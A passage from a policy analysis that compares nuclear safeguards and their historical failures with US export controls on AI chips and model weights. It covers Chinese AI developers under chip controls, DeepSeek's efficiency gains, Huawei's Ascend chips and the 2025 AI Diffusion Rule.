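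Accounting and inspection worked well here. The samples showed within months that a closed country's declaration was false, without a defector's help. Supplier controls mattered less, since North Korea had built its reactor largely on its own from a published British design. However, the analysis couldn't establish how much plutonium was missing. When the IAEA asked to inspect the two waste sites in February 1993, North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty.

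An agreement with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium program from 1994 until the agreement collapsed in 2002. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The freeze accounted for most of the considerable delay before that test, and diplomats could negotiate it because inspectors had warned about the program.

### Iran before 2003

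In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. The Natanz facility turned out to be an enrichment plant. Western intelligence agencies probably already knew about it, but the IAEA's inspectors had not found it.

Iran argued that it did not have to declare the plant yet. Under an older rule that still applied to it, a state had to report a new facility only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. That defence didn't cover inspectors' other findings in 2003, including unreported uranium imports and enrichment experiments at an undeclared workshop. Iran later admitted that it had been working on enrichment for about eighteen years.

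Sampling was useful again once inspectors knew where to go. Iran claimed it had made its enrichment machines entirely domestically. Inspectors found traces of enriched uranium that didn't fit this account, and Iran then admitted that parts had come from abroad. Much of the evidence pointed to Pakistan.

### The Khan network

In the early 1970s, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European uranium enrichment company. He gained access to designs he did not need for his job. A colleague, Frits Veerman, reported his suspicions about Khan, but their employer did little. Khan returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with copies of the designs and knowledge of which companies supplied the parts. He used both to build Pakistan's enrichment program and later sold equipment, drawings and advice to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

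Several layers failed one after another. Vetting and workplace security failed in the Netherlands. Supplier controls failed because the network spread its orders over many companies and countries, so a single order seldom looked like part of a nuclear plant. The network also had parts made in places with weak export laws, including at a factory in Malaysia, which did not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Safeguards failed because Pakistan was outside the treaty and the network's customers did not declare what they bought.

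American and British intelligence officers eventually penetrated the network. In October 2003 German and Italian authorities diverted a ship, the BBC China, to an Italian port and removed containers of enrichment parts bound for Libya. Two months later Libya gave up its program. The interception made the program hard for Libya to deny, but it was only part of the reason Libya gave it up. Libya had already opened secret talks with Britain and the United States in March 2003, hoping to escape sanctions and isolation.

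In 2008 the IAEA reported that members of the network had held sensitive designs in electronic form. The authorities could confiscate the cargo, but nobody could be sure how many copies of the designs remained.

| Case | Controls that failed | What exposed it | A rule that addresses the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Inspection of declared sites; supplier lists | War, unrestricted inspection, a defector | Dual-use list (1992); Additional Protocol (1997) |
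| North Korea, 1992 | None that was fully in force | Sample analysis, satellite images | Wider use of sampling |
| Iran, 2002 | Inspection of declared sites; supplier controls | An opposition group, then sampling | Duty to report a plant once the state decides to build it |
| Khan network, 2003 | Vetting; supplier controls; safeguards | Intelligence, interception at sea | UN duty on all states to control exports (2004) |

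In all four cases, important evidence came from outside the formal regime. Intelligence agencies, defectors and exiles had their own reasons for revealing what they knew, and inspectors depended on them to learn where to look. Yet inspectors could establish facts that other governments would accept, which exile groups and foreign intelligence agencies often can't do on their own. Inspection and intelligence together probably achieved more than either would have separately.

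### What the Additional Protocol changed

Iraq had shown that the IAEA could confirm a declaration was correct without knowing whether it was complete. In 1993 the agency began a review called Programme 93+2, which led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, an agreement that a state can add to its comprehensive safeguards agreement.

In addition to its stock of nuclear material, a state with a protocol must report its uranium mines, research on the nuclear fuel cycle (even when no nuclear material is involved), factories that make certain equipment, and exports of goods on the trigger list. Inspectors can ask to visit other buildings on a nuclear site or other places in the country, usually at 24 hours' notice, and can take samples there to look for traces of undeclared work. They can also compare one country's declared exports with another's declared imports, using reports that used to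 go only to export officials.

These powers changed how the IAEA plans its work. It now studies acquisition paths, the sequences of steps by which a state could obtain a significant quantity of nuclear material. In the glossary's example, a state diverts declared spent fuel, separates the plutonium in secret at a declared facility, and finishes the work at a hidden site. An inspector who can detect any one of those steps can detect the plan. The analysis leaves out judgements about whether the government intends to cheat.

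If the IAEA finds no sign of diversion and no sign of undeclared activity anywhere in a state, it can draw what it calls a "broader conclusion" that all of the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It may then reduce routine checks at some facilities, because spent fuel is less worrying in a country that has no secret plant to process it. Better information about hidden plants therefore reduces the work of accounting for nuclear material. This is one of the few cases in which adding one layer of control has made another less work.

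South Korea is an early example of the protocol working. Its first declaration under the protocol, in 2004, disclosed that its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium in an unreported experiment four years earlier. The IAEA had asked about the laboratory before but had no right to enter it.

However, the protocol is voluntary. According to the IAEA, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force at the end of June 2025, but 47 of them had no Additional Protocol. The EU (2026) reported that 75 states had received broader conclusions and that evaluations were still under way for another 63. Syria has never brought a protocol into force. In 2007 Israel bombed a building there that inspectors had not found, and the IAEA later judged that it was very likely a reactor.

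### Iran since June 2025

Iran applied the protocol provisionally from 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to 2021 but never ratified it. Even after Iran stopped applying it, inspectors kept visiting the country's declared enrichment plants and measured the stock of enriched uranium very precisely. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) gives the IAEA's last estimate, for 13 June 2025, as 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. That is a little over ten significant quantities.

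Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day, and the United States later joined in. The IAEA stopped all field work in Iran for its inspectors' safety (IAEA, 2025). In September 2025, Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on how inspections might resume. Iran let inspectors into undamaged facilities, but the agency said in March 2026 that Iran had neither reported on the bombed ones nor given access to them (IAEA, 2026). A new war had started on 28 February, and field work had stopped again. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told its board that inspectors returned in early June, but only to the Bushehr nuclear power station (IAEA, 2026).

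Little had changed by the end of the year. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026 for breaking its obligations, the first such referral in twenty years. In November the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared nuclear material. It also doesn't know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025, the day before inspectors were due to visit.

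Iran now ties inspectors' access to its nuclear sites to wider political demands. In Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* (2026), a report in Arabic, Grossi says Iranian officials have told him that inspectors can't return without a broader political agreement. The same report quotes Iran's deputy foreign minister, who suspects that the inspections would be used to assess how well American weapons had worked. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reject such reasons. In a joint statement that appears in The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* (2026), they maintain that no technical obstacle prevents access. The most recent statement is from the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, who said that the IAEA must condemn the attacks before it could demand inspections. The Jewish Press quotes him in a hostile editorial, *Debunking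 Iran’s Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026).

This was a common-cause failure. The seemingly separate layers of accounting reports, inspections and surveillance all depended, at the bombed sites, on Iran's cooperation and on peace, so they stopped together. Inspectors aimed to detect a diversion within a month, but by then they had been unable to check for about eighteen months. Their lack of access isn't evidence that Iran has diverted anything, but if it has, safeguards would not have revealed it. The seals that inspectors left behind don't help much while nobody can check them.

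### The states that held back

The four historical failures are known only because somebody discovered them. A secret program that a government ran and then closed might never appear in the record. If inspectors and intelligence agencies discover half of all secret programs, four known cases imply about eight in total, but nobody knows the true rate. The known cases also overstate the value of the methods that exposed them, such as defectors and satellites, because the programs those methods missed are not on the list.

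There is also an opposite bias, since a government that gave up the idea of a bomb because it expected inspectors to catch it leaves little trace either. The glossary lists deterrence as one of the purposes of safeguards but describes it as essentially impossible to quantify.

Nuclear weapons have spread to fewer countries than President Kennedy warned they might. In 1963 he said that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them by the 1970s, and nine have them today. By common counts, about thirty governments have explored building nuclear weapons and ten have built them. One of the ten, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal before disclosing it in 1993.

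Controls explain only part of this restraint. Sweden had the industry and the scientists to build a bomb and decided in the 1960s that it would be safer without one. South Korea and Taiwan stopped their programs under pressure from the United States, which they relied on for protection. Argentina and Brazil gave up their rivalry as civilian governments replaced military ones. Many other governments never wanted nuclear weapons, so their compliance is weak evidence that safeguards would have stopped them.

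But political reasons and controls also affect each other. A government finds it easier to renounce a weapon if inspections show that its neighbours have done the same. Controls also made weapons programs slower and more expensive, which gave governments time to change their minds and diplomats time to persuade them. Libya bought equipment for years without getting a working enrichment plant, though its lack of engineers probably had as much to do with that as any export control. The regime seems to have made bombs harder to build and promises easier to trust. That seems to have been enough to stop states that wanted a bomb only weakly or briefly, though it did not stop Pakistan or North Korea.

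### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it breaks

The strongest similarity is between fissile material and advanced chips. Officials can count both, few organisations can make either, and both can also be controlled further up the supply chain, through limits on enrichment equipment or chipmaking machines. Chip smugglers can use the same methods as the Khan network, such as splitting orders, using front companies and shipping through countries with weak controls.

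Ansari also borrows a standard of proof from the IAEA. He argues that hardware for monitoring AI should reliably show evidence if a state tampers with it, as a seal on a container of uranium does, but need not make tampering impossible. Several proposed AI treaties borrow more broadly from the nuclear regime.

The bottleneck is weaker for AI, though. A significant quantity of plutonium has been 8 kg for decades, because it depends mainly on physics. The IAEA also monitors a few possible substitutes for plutonium and uranium, such as neptunium. Computing has no comparable fixed quantity, because algorithms keep improving and frontier developers keep using more compute. Ansari cites an estimate that the compute used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months, while the threshold in the EU's AI Act stays fixed until officials revise it. A regulator who wanted an AI counterpart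 to the significant quantity would have to keep recalculating it, and there is no agreed way to do so.

Civilian use complicates controls on chips more than controls on nuclear material. Few civilian activities need highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, so a country with a large stock would need to explain it. A country with a hundred thousand advanced chips may be using them for search engines, drug research or weather forecasts. Physical inspection also reveals less about chips. A sample from a wall can show that somebody once enriched uranium in the room, but a chip carries no such trace of the models it has trained. Ansari reports that software classifiers have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from data such as power use and network traffic. Those tests involved cooperative cloud providers, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against operators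 who disguise their work. Inspectors would face this problem at commercial data centers whose owners have legitimate secrets to protect.

States accepted inspectors under the NPT partly because they wanted reactors, fuel and technical help, and suppliers could make safeguards a condition of the sale. American chip controls on China offer no comparable bargain, so China has little reason to admit inspectors or to report what it has. Without such reports, an AI regime would lack the nuclear regime's innermost layer and would have to rely on the outer ones, suppliers and intelligence agencies.

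Model weights fit the comparison worst. Material accounting works because matter is conserved. If someone takes 8 kg of plutonium, the store holds 8 kg less, and a good enough measurement will show it. Copying a set of weights leaves the original intact, so even a perfect inventory would show nothing missing. Khan's stolen designs are a closer nuclear parallel, because the originals also stayed in place when he copied them. But Pakistan still needed years of work and a lot of imported parts to turn those designs into enriched uranium, which gave export officials and intelligence agencies many chances to notice. Someone who steals weights needs only enough hardware to run them. Later controls could sometimes make up for a theft in the nuclear regime, but an AI developer can't expect them to, so it has to stop the first copy from leaving.

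## Chinese developers under US chip controls since 2022

For most of the time since October 2022, the United States has tried to hold back Chinese AI mainly by restricting chips. No American control on model weights took effect in that period, and Chinese developers could read published research and download open-weight models. Their record is the closest available test of compute controls alone, but an imperfect one because Washington also restricted chipmaking equipment, some Chinese companies used smuggled chips or rented chips abroad, and Beijing eventually began to block chips that Washington was willing to sell.

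### What Chinese companies could buy

The first rule restricted a chip only if it was both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia then sold the H800 in China, which matched the H100's speed for AI work but had slower links to other chips. BIS closed this loophole a year after the first rule, and Nvidia turned to the much slower H20.

| Date | Change in US policy | Nvidia's best legal offer in China |
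|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence required at the equivalent of 4,800 TPP, if links to other chips also reached 600 GB per second | A800, later H800 |
| October 2023 | Link speed dropped from the test; performance per square millimetre added | H20 |
| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | Nothing comparable |
| August 2025 | H20 licences offered in return for 15 per cent of revenue | H20 |
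| January 2026 | Case-by-case review below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 GB per second of memory bandwidth | H200 |

The month before the January 2026 rule, President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 and of the MI325X, a chip from Nvidia's American rival AMD, in exchange for a 25 per cent fee (JD Supra, 2026). The main conditions were that shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers, buyers had to screen their own users, and a laboratory in the United States had to test the chips (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026). According to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), the easier review covered only exports from the United States, and officials would still refuse by default to let the same chips go to China from anywhere else. Since TSMC makes the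 H200 in Taiwan, each chip had to travel through the United States, where the government could collect its 25 per cent as an import duty.

Few H200s reached Chinese data centers at first. In May, Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the Commerce Department had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy the chip but Nvidia had delivered none. The buyers had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2 per cent of its revenue. On 17 November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

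Financial Express, again citing Reuters, reports that several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. If that number is right, Nvidia can't have booked most of those chips as sales in the October quarter, because $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be only $4,000 each, a fraction of the price of an H200. Chinese officials were holding up the chips in Hong Kong, so a comparison of Chinese AI before and after January 2026 would partly measure Beijing's import policy as well as the effect of American controls.

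### Replacing compute with research

A developer with too few chips can put more effort into research and try to get better results from the chips it has. Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula that gives the output from each combination of inputs. With compute K, research effort L and equal shares for both, a common version is

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

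Here σ is the elasticity of substitution. If compute (K) and effort (L) both start at 1, output is also 1. After compute is halved, output returns to 1 when L^ρ = 2 − 0.5^ρ. With σ at 2, ρ is ½ and L must rise to (2 − 0.707)², or 1.67. With σ at 1, output is the square root of K × L, so L must double. With σ at 0.5, ρ is −1 and 1/L would have to equal 0, so no finite amount of effort can restore output to 1.

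| Elasticity (σ) | Research effort needed if compute halves | If compute falls to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.67 times | 2.8 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | No amount is enough |
| 0.5 | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

The size of the cut in compute matters as much as the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.7, a company can make up for a mild shortage by adding researchers, but once it has less than about a fifth of the compute it needs, adding more can't restore its output.

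Estimates of σ for AI research come from a debate over nearly the same question, whether AI could speed up its own development without more chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It estimates how readily companies substitute between compute and employees from how much more compute they buy per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. This gave an elasticity of 2.58. When the paper instead measured compute by how many experiments near the size of a company's largest models it could run, the estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A company that lost half its compute would need about 1.6 times the research effort to compensate if the elasticity were 2.58, but no amount of research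 effort would compensate if it were zero.

The results differ because an arithmetic operation became much cheaper over the decade while a frontier experiment became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, which means they were switching to the cheaper input if the operation is the right unit, or paying more for something they couldn't do without if the experiment is. *Estimating the Substitutability between Compute and Cognitive Labor in AI Research* favours counting experiments in its forum version, though not strongly.

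They also had no data on research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, which would make research compute nine times training compute. A wrong ratio would bias the elasticity only if the true ratio changed over the decade, and nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and suggest that companies give research teams random amounts of staff and compute or, more cheaply, ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of either.

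Others have argued from history. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies AI trends, cited an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson thought the figure for AI was probably higher, between about 0.83 and 1. He reasoned that algorithms had kept improving even though training runs had grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, leaving developers able to run fewer and fewer experiments near the frontier. A reply to the Alignment Forum copy of the paper mocked the low estimates by imagining a company whose only computer is a man with an abacus. Under the same formula, modern chips could speed up its research only about fourfold. This is a good reason to distrust the formula across huge changes in compute, but a weaker one for a Chinese company with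 a half or a tenth of its rivals' compute.

### Turning efficiency into time

Efficiency gains can also be measured without knowing what produced them. Researchers estimate how fast the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls. If it falls by a factor of g each year, making up a tenfold shortage takes

years = log(10) / log(g)

| Yearly efficiency gain | Years to make up a tenfold shortage |
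|---|---|
| 1.5x | 5.7 |
| 2.5x | 2.5 |
| 3x | 2.1 |
| 6x | 1.3 |
| 10x | 1.0 |
| 60x | 0.6 |

All of these rates fall within the range of published estimates, which vary mainly with what they include. The review by Cunningham and colleagues gives 3x for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and either 3.5x or 10x for the whole development process. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which put many tests of AI on a single scale, found faster gains than earlier work. The 60x comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which looked at the least compute any developer needed to match an ability already reached. That estimate depends on the analyst's subjective weights. It may also be high because latecomers can copy methods, or distil models, that the pioneers did not have.

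Algorithmic progress may help developers less when they are short of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that pretraining has become 2.5x more efficient a year at frontier scale but only 1.5x at small scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) helps to explain the difference by showing that some inventions give the most help to developers that already have the most compute. It found that the Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the older kind of network it replaced to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one.

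Even the full gains from greater efficiency don't make up for a developer's shortage of chips, because its rivals get the same gains. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of greater efficiency. More developers can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and each developer gets more performance from a given budget (the performance effect). If a Chinese company has a tenth of an American company's compute and both become 3x more efficient each year, the Chinese company takes 2.1 years to reach the American company's starting point. By then the American company has also become ten times more efficient, so it is still 2.1 years ahead.

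Pilz and colleagues allow that the gap can close if better performance stops being useful beyond some ceiling, since the others can then catch up. The gap can also widen if the leader raises its spending faster or keeps its discoveries to itself. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training in detail in 2019 but published almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023. DeepSeek, by contrast, has published many of its methods, so its American rivals can use them on more chips than DeepSeek has.

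Whether greater efficiency defeats chip controls therefore depends on their purpose. A government that wants to stay ahead of a rival loses little when everyone becomes more efficient. If it wants to prevent the rival from getting one dangerous AI capability, such as help with designing a pathogen, the controls only delay the rival by the number of years shown in the table.

### What DeepSeek disclosed

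DeepSeek trained its V3 model under the controls, using 2,048 H800s for just under 2.8 million chip-hours, according to its December 2024 technical report. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that came to $5.6 million. Meta had used about 31 million H100 hours to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model that V3 matched or beat on most of DeepSeek's tests.

The report states that the $5.6 million leaves out earlier research and experiments, a caveat that much of the press coverage omitted. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that both OpenAI and Chinese companies use only about a tenth of their research and development compute on final training runs. If that held for DeepSeek, all the compute behind V3 would have cost nearer $56 million, before salaries. DeepSeek later put the cost of the additional training for R1, the reasoning model that made it famous in January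 2025, at about $294,000. That training started from V3, so the figure leaves out the cost of V3 itself.

Several of V3's savings came from doing less arithmetic. The model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each word or piece of a word it processes. DeepSeek also did most of the heavy calculation with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. Its engineers also worked around the slow links that Nvidia had built into the H800 to satisfy the 2022 rule. They limited how many machines each piece of text was sent to and set aside part of every chip to manage traffic between machines. DeepSeek thus substituted research for compute, though on a chip that matched the H100's speed at AI arithmetic. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 in China until October 2023, so V3 is better evidence about the first threshold than about the stricter ones that followed.

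DeepSeek has continued to describe compute as a constraint despite its efficiency gains. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money, was holding the company back. In a paper on V3.2 at the end of 2025, the company said the model had narrower general knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote much of its own to research. When BIS restricted rented chips that November, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*.

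In the V3.2 paper, DeepSeek admitted a specific weakness that one would expect from less training, and the admission did nothing to help it sell the model. Complaints from executives who want more chips are less reliable, because they have an interest in complaining and a shortage is a convenient excuse for a weaker model.

### How far domestic chips replaced imports

Huawei is China's leading maker of AI chips, which it sells under the name Ascend. It expected about $12 billion in revenue from them in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026 with software tuned for Huawei's chips, and Alibaba and Tencent offered the model on their clouds within hours. Demand raised the price of Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, by a reported 20 per cent.

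Estimates of Nvidia's and Huawei's shares of the Chinese AI chip market in 2025 differ widely. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026) gives a Chinese count of 2.2 million chips from Nvidia, or 55 per cent of the market, and 812,000 from Huawei. ServerNews' *Huawei сравняла долю с NVIDIA на китайском рынке ИИ-чипов* (2026) cites an estimate by the investment bank Bernstein that each company sold about $8.2 billion worth of chips. Together, these figures imply an average price of about $3,700 for Nvidia's chips and $10,000 for Huawei's. Either the two estimates cover different products, or many of the Nvidia chips were cheap and weak.

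Estimates for 2026 differ more. The research firm TrendForce projected that domestic chips would take nearly 90 per cent of sales, and Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May that the company's share had fallen to zero. But Yeniçağ's *Çin pazarında yapay zekâ depremi* (2026), a Turkish report on an industry survey, still puts Nvidia first in the first half of the year, with 678,000 chips (34 per cent) to Huawei's 572,000 (28 per cent). Huang was presumably referring to new official sales, while the survey might include old stock and unofficial imports. Huawei's Eric Xu claimed in the autumn that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in China, but Huawei acknowledged in its press release, described in ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), that reliable figures for Nvidia were hard to get. A domestic share somewhat above half is probably the safest estimate for mid-2026.

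Market share is also a poor measure of what the chips can do. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei aimed to make about 750,000 950PR chips in 2026. Huawei rates the chip at 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 8,000, about half that of an H200. A full year's output would equal about 380,000 H200s in raw speed, well below the 600,000 reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) finds that domestic chips have gained most of the market without displacing Nvidia from the most demanding work. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese models that suggest their developers trained them on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips.

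### Binding controls or faster self-reliance

One reading of this record is that the controls are limiting Chinese developers. They say they are short of compute, Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand, and companies still go to some trouble to train on foreign chips. SMIC, the foundry that makes the 950PR, can't buy ASML's most advanced lithography machines and gets far fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC does. Chinese companies have still built good models, but if Pilz and colleagues are right, effective compute controls should result in good models that trail the leading ones.

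On the opposite reading, the controls gave Huawei a protected market. Some officials in Washington came to share this view, and Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that they allowed H200 sales partly to slow China's drive for chip independence. Without the controls, Chinese cloud companies would have had little reason to leave Nvidia's established software, and DeepSeek would have had less reason to prepare V4 for Ascend. Beijing's willingness to leave hundreds of thousands of H200s in Hong Kong suggests that by 2026 it valued a domestic chip industry more than immediate relief.

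It is hard to say how much of that industry the controls created. Beijing set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and Huawei launched its first large AI training chip in 2019, so the effort was well under way before the October 2022 rule. As a rough measure of the later effect, Bernstein forecast that Huawei would have 55 to 60 per cent of the market in 2026 if H200s stayed out of China and 45 to 48 per cent if they came in. But Huawei was selling everything it could make, so more imports would have cut its share without necessarily cutting its output. For now, SMIC's capacity limits Chinese chip production more than demand does.

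The two readings are therefore compatible. Chip controls probably left Chinese developers with less compute in 2026 than they would otherwise have had, while sending customers to Huawei and giving it money to invest. Huawei can turn that money into more compute only as fast as SMIC can make working chips, and the restrictions on chipmaking equipment slow SMIC down. Without those restrictions, a ban on selling finished chips would probably have sped up China's self-reliance more and denied it less compute.

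## The US AI Diffusion Rule of 2025

Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips at home could still buy them through foreign subsidiaries or rent them abroad. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) to obstruct both routes. The rule extended the chip controls to the whole world and, for the first time, applied export controls to model weights. It also set security conditions for foreign data centers that wanted large numbers of chips. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, but two days before that deadline the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule therefore shows in detail how a layered regime could be designed, but it provides no evidence of how well such a regime works.

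### Three groups of countries

The first group consisted of the United States and 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS chose the allies because their governments had acted to prevent the diversion of advanced technology and their companies were likely to use AI in ways that served common security interests. Companies from the group could generally buy chips for use in these countries without a licence if they first certified that they would not pass the chips on to outsiders or let outsiders rent them to train controlled models.

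The embargoed group consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS kept its existing policy of normally refusing them licences. All other countries faced a cap.

How the rule treated a company depended on where the company and its parent had their headquarters, as well as where it wanted the chips. A Chinese company's German subsidiary didn't count as German, for example. BIS considered headquarters because companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries with no controls.

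BIS would normally approve licences for each capped country until the chips licensed since the start of 2025 reached 790 million TPP, and then refuse further licences until the end of 2027. AGORA's archived copy of the legal text, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), shows that a country's cap could rise by up to 100 per cent if its government gave Washington suitable assurances. The basic cap equals about 49,900 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each. Newer chips would use up the cap faster. It would allow only about 14,100 B300s if BIS counted them at their 4-bit speed.

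Buyers had two main ways around the national cap. Under the small-order exception, a buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. A company could also become a validated end user, which meant that BIS had approved it in advance to receive chips for its data centers.

Companies from the allied group could apply for universal status, which let them build data centers anywhere outside the embargoed group. They had to keep at least 75 per cent of their advanced computing power in allied countries and could put no more than 7 per cent in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), found no precedent in US export regulations for telling companies where to keep their computing power.

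Companies from any country outside the embargoed group could apply for national status, but each approval covered only one country. It came with a limit that rose every quarter until 2027. Gibson Dunn reports that BIS set these limits to trail the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need by about twelve months.

| Limit | Millions of TPP | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 | 1,700 |
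| National cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 | 49,900 |
| National cap with government assurances | up to 1,580 | 99,800 |
| National validated user, second quarter of 2025 | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| National validated user, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| National validated user, end of 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| National validated user, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

Neither small orders nor validated users' chips counted against the national cap. By 2027, one validated company could have held more than six times as much computing power as BIS would license to all the other companies in its country. So the cap did little to limit a country's total computing power. It mainly pressured large buyers to accept BIS's conditions, which BIS acknowledged was one of the cap's purposes.

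### Control over model weights

The rule added Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091 to the US list of controlled items. This category covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, BIS considered training compute a reasonable proxy for a model's performance.

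Suppose an H100 sustains 400 trillion operations per second during training, about 40 per cent of its top speed with 16-bit numbers. A training run of 10^26 operations would take 50,000 H100s about 58 days, and 1,700 H100s more than four and a half years. A capped country that put its whole allowance into one cluster could therefore have trained a controlled model without exceeding the cap. BIS said the caps would allow any model short of the frontier, and it expected future frontier models to need much larger clusters.

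Sending controlled weights to any country required a licence. An exception allowed companies from the allied group to hold them anywhere outside the embargoed countries if the facility met the main security conditions. BIS would normally refuse a licence for a company from anywhere else, however good its security was.

The control also covered model weights produced outside the United States. BIS used a foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to foreign goods made with American technology. BIS treated a data center full of controlled chips as a factory and the weights as its product. A Brazilian company that trained a large enough model in Brazil on Nvidia chips would need a US license to send the weights to Portugal. Gibson Dunn called the provision's scope "breathtaking" and doubted that foreign developers would all learn of it or comply with it. Even before this rule,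 BIS had claimed control over more foreign products than it could easily police.

Open-weight models were exempt because US export controls generally do not apply to published technology. A closed model was also exempt if it was no more capable than the best open-weight model, even if training it had taken more than 10^26 operations. To apply this test, companies had to work out how much compute it would take to match the best published model on a set of widely used benchmarks. The threshold would therefore rise whenever somebody published a better model.

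ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that a model built on an open one lost the exemption if its further training used too much compute. The limit was 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the compute used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher.

### Security conditions for data centers

To become a validated user, a company had to show that no embargoed country controlled it and that it had no ties to those countries' armed forces or intelligence services. It also had to end any dependence on advanced chips and networking equipment from companies based in those countries. Shipments needed a secure chain of custody, and the company had to report any theft to BIS within 30 days.

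Its data centers had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to certify this every year. Server rooms could not have windows, and the site needed round-the-clock patrols or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time.

Controlled weights had to be stored on machines that no other organisation used. The operator had to limit the rate at which data could leave through each interface to the weights. If that limit allowed the weights to be copied out in six months or less, the operator had to restrict the interface to a narrow set of functions and secure it against extraction. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in 8 bits, takes up one terabyte. Copying it in six months would require a steady 63,000 bytes per second, or roughly 10,000 English words per second. A popular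 model produces text faster than that, so these stricter requirements would probably have applied to most commercial services.

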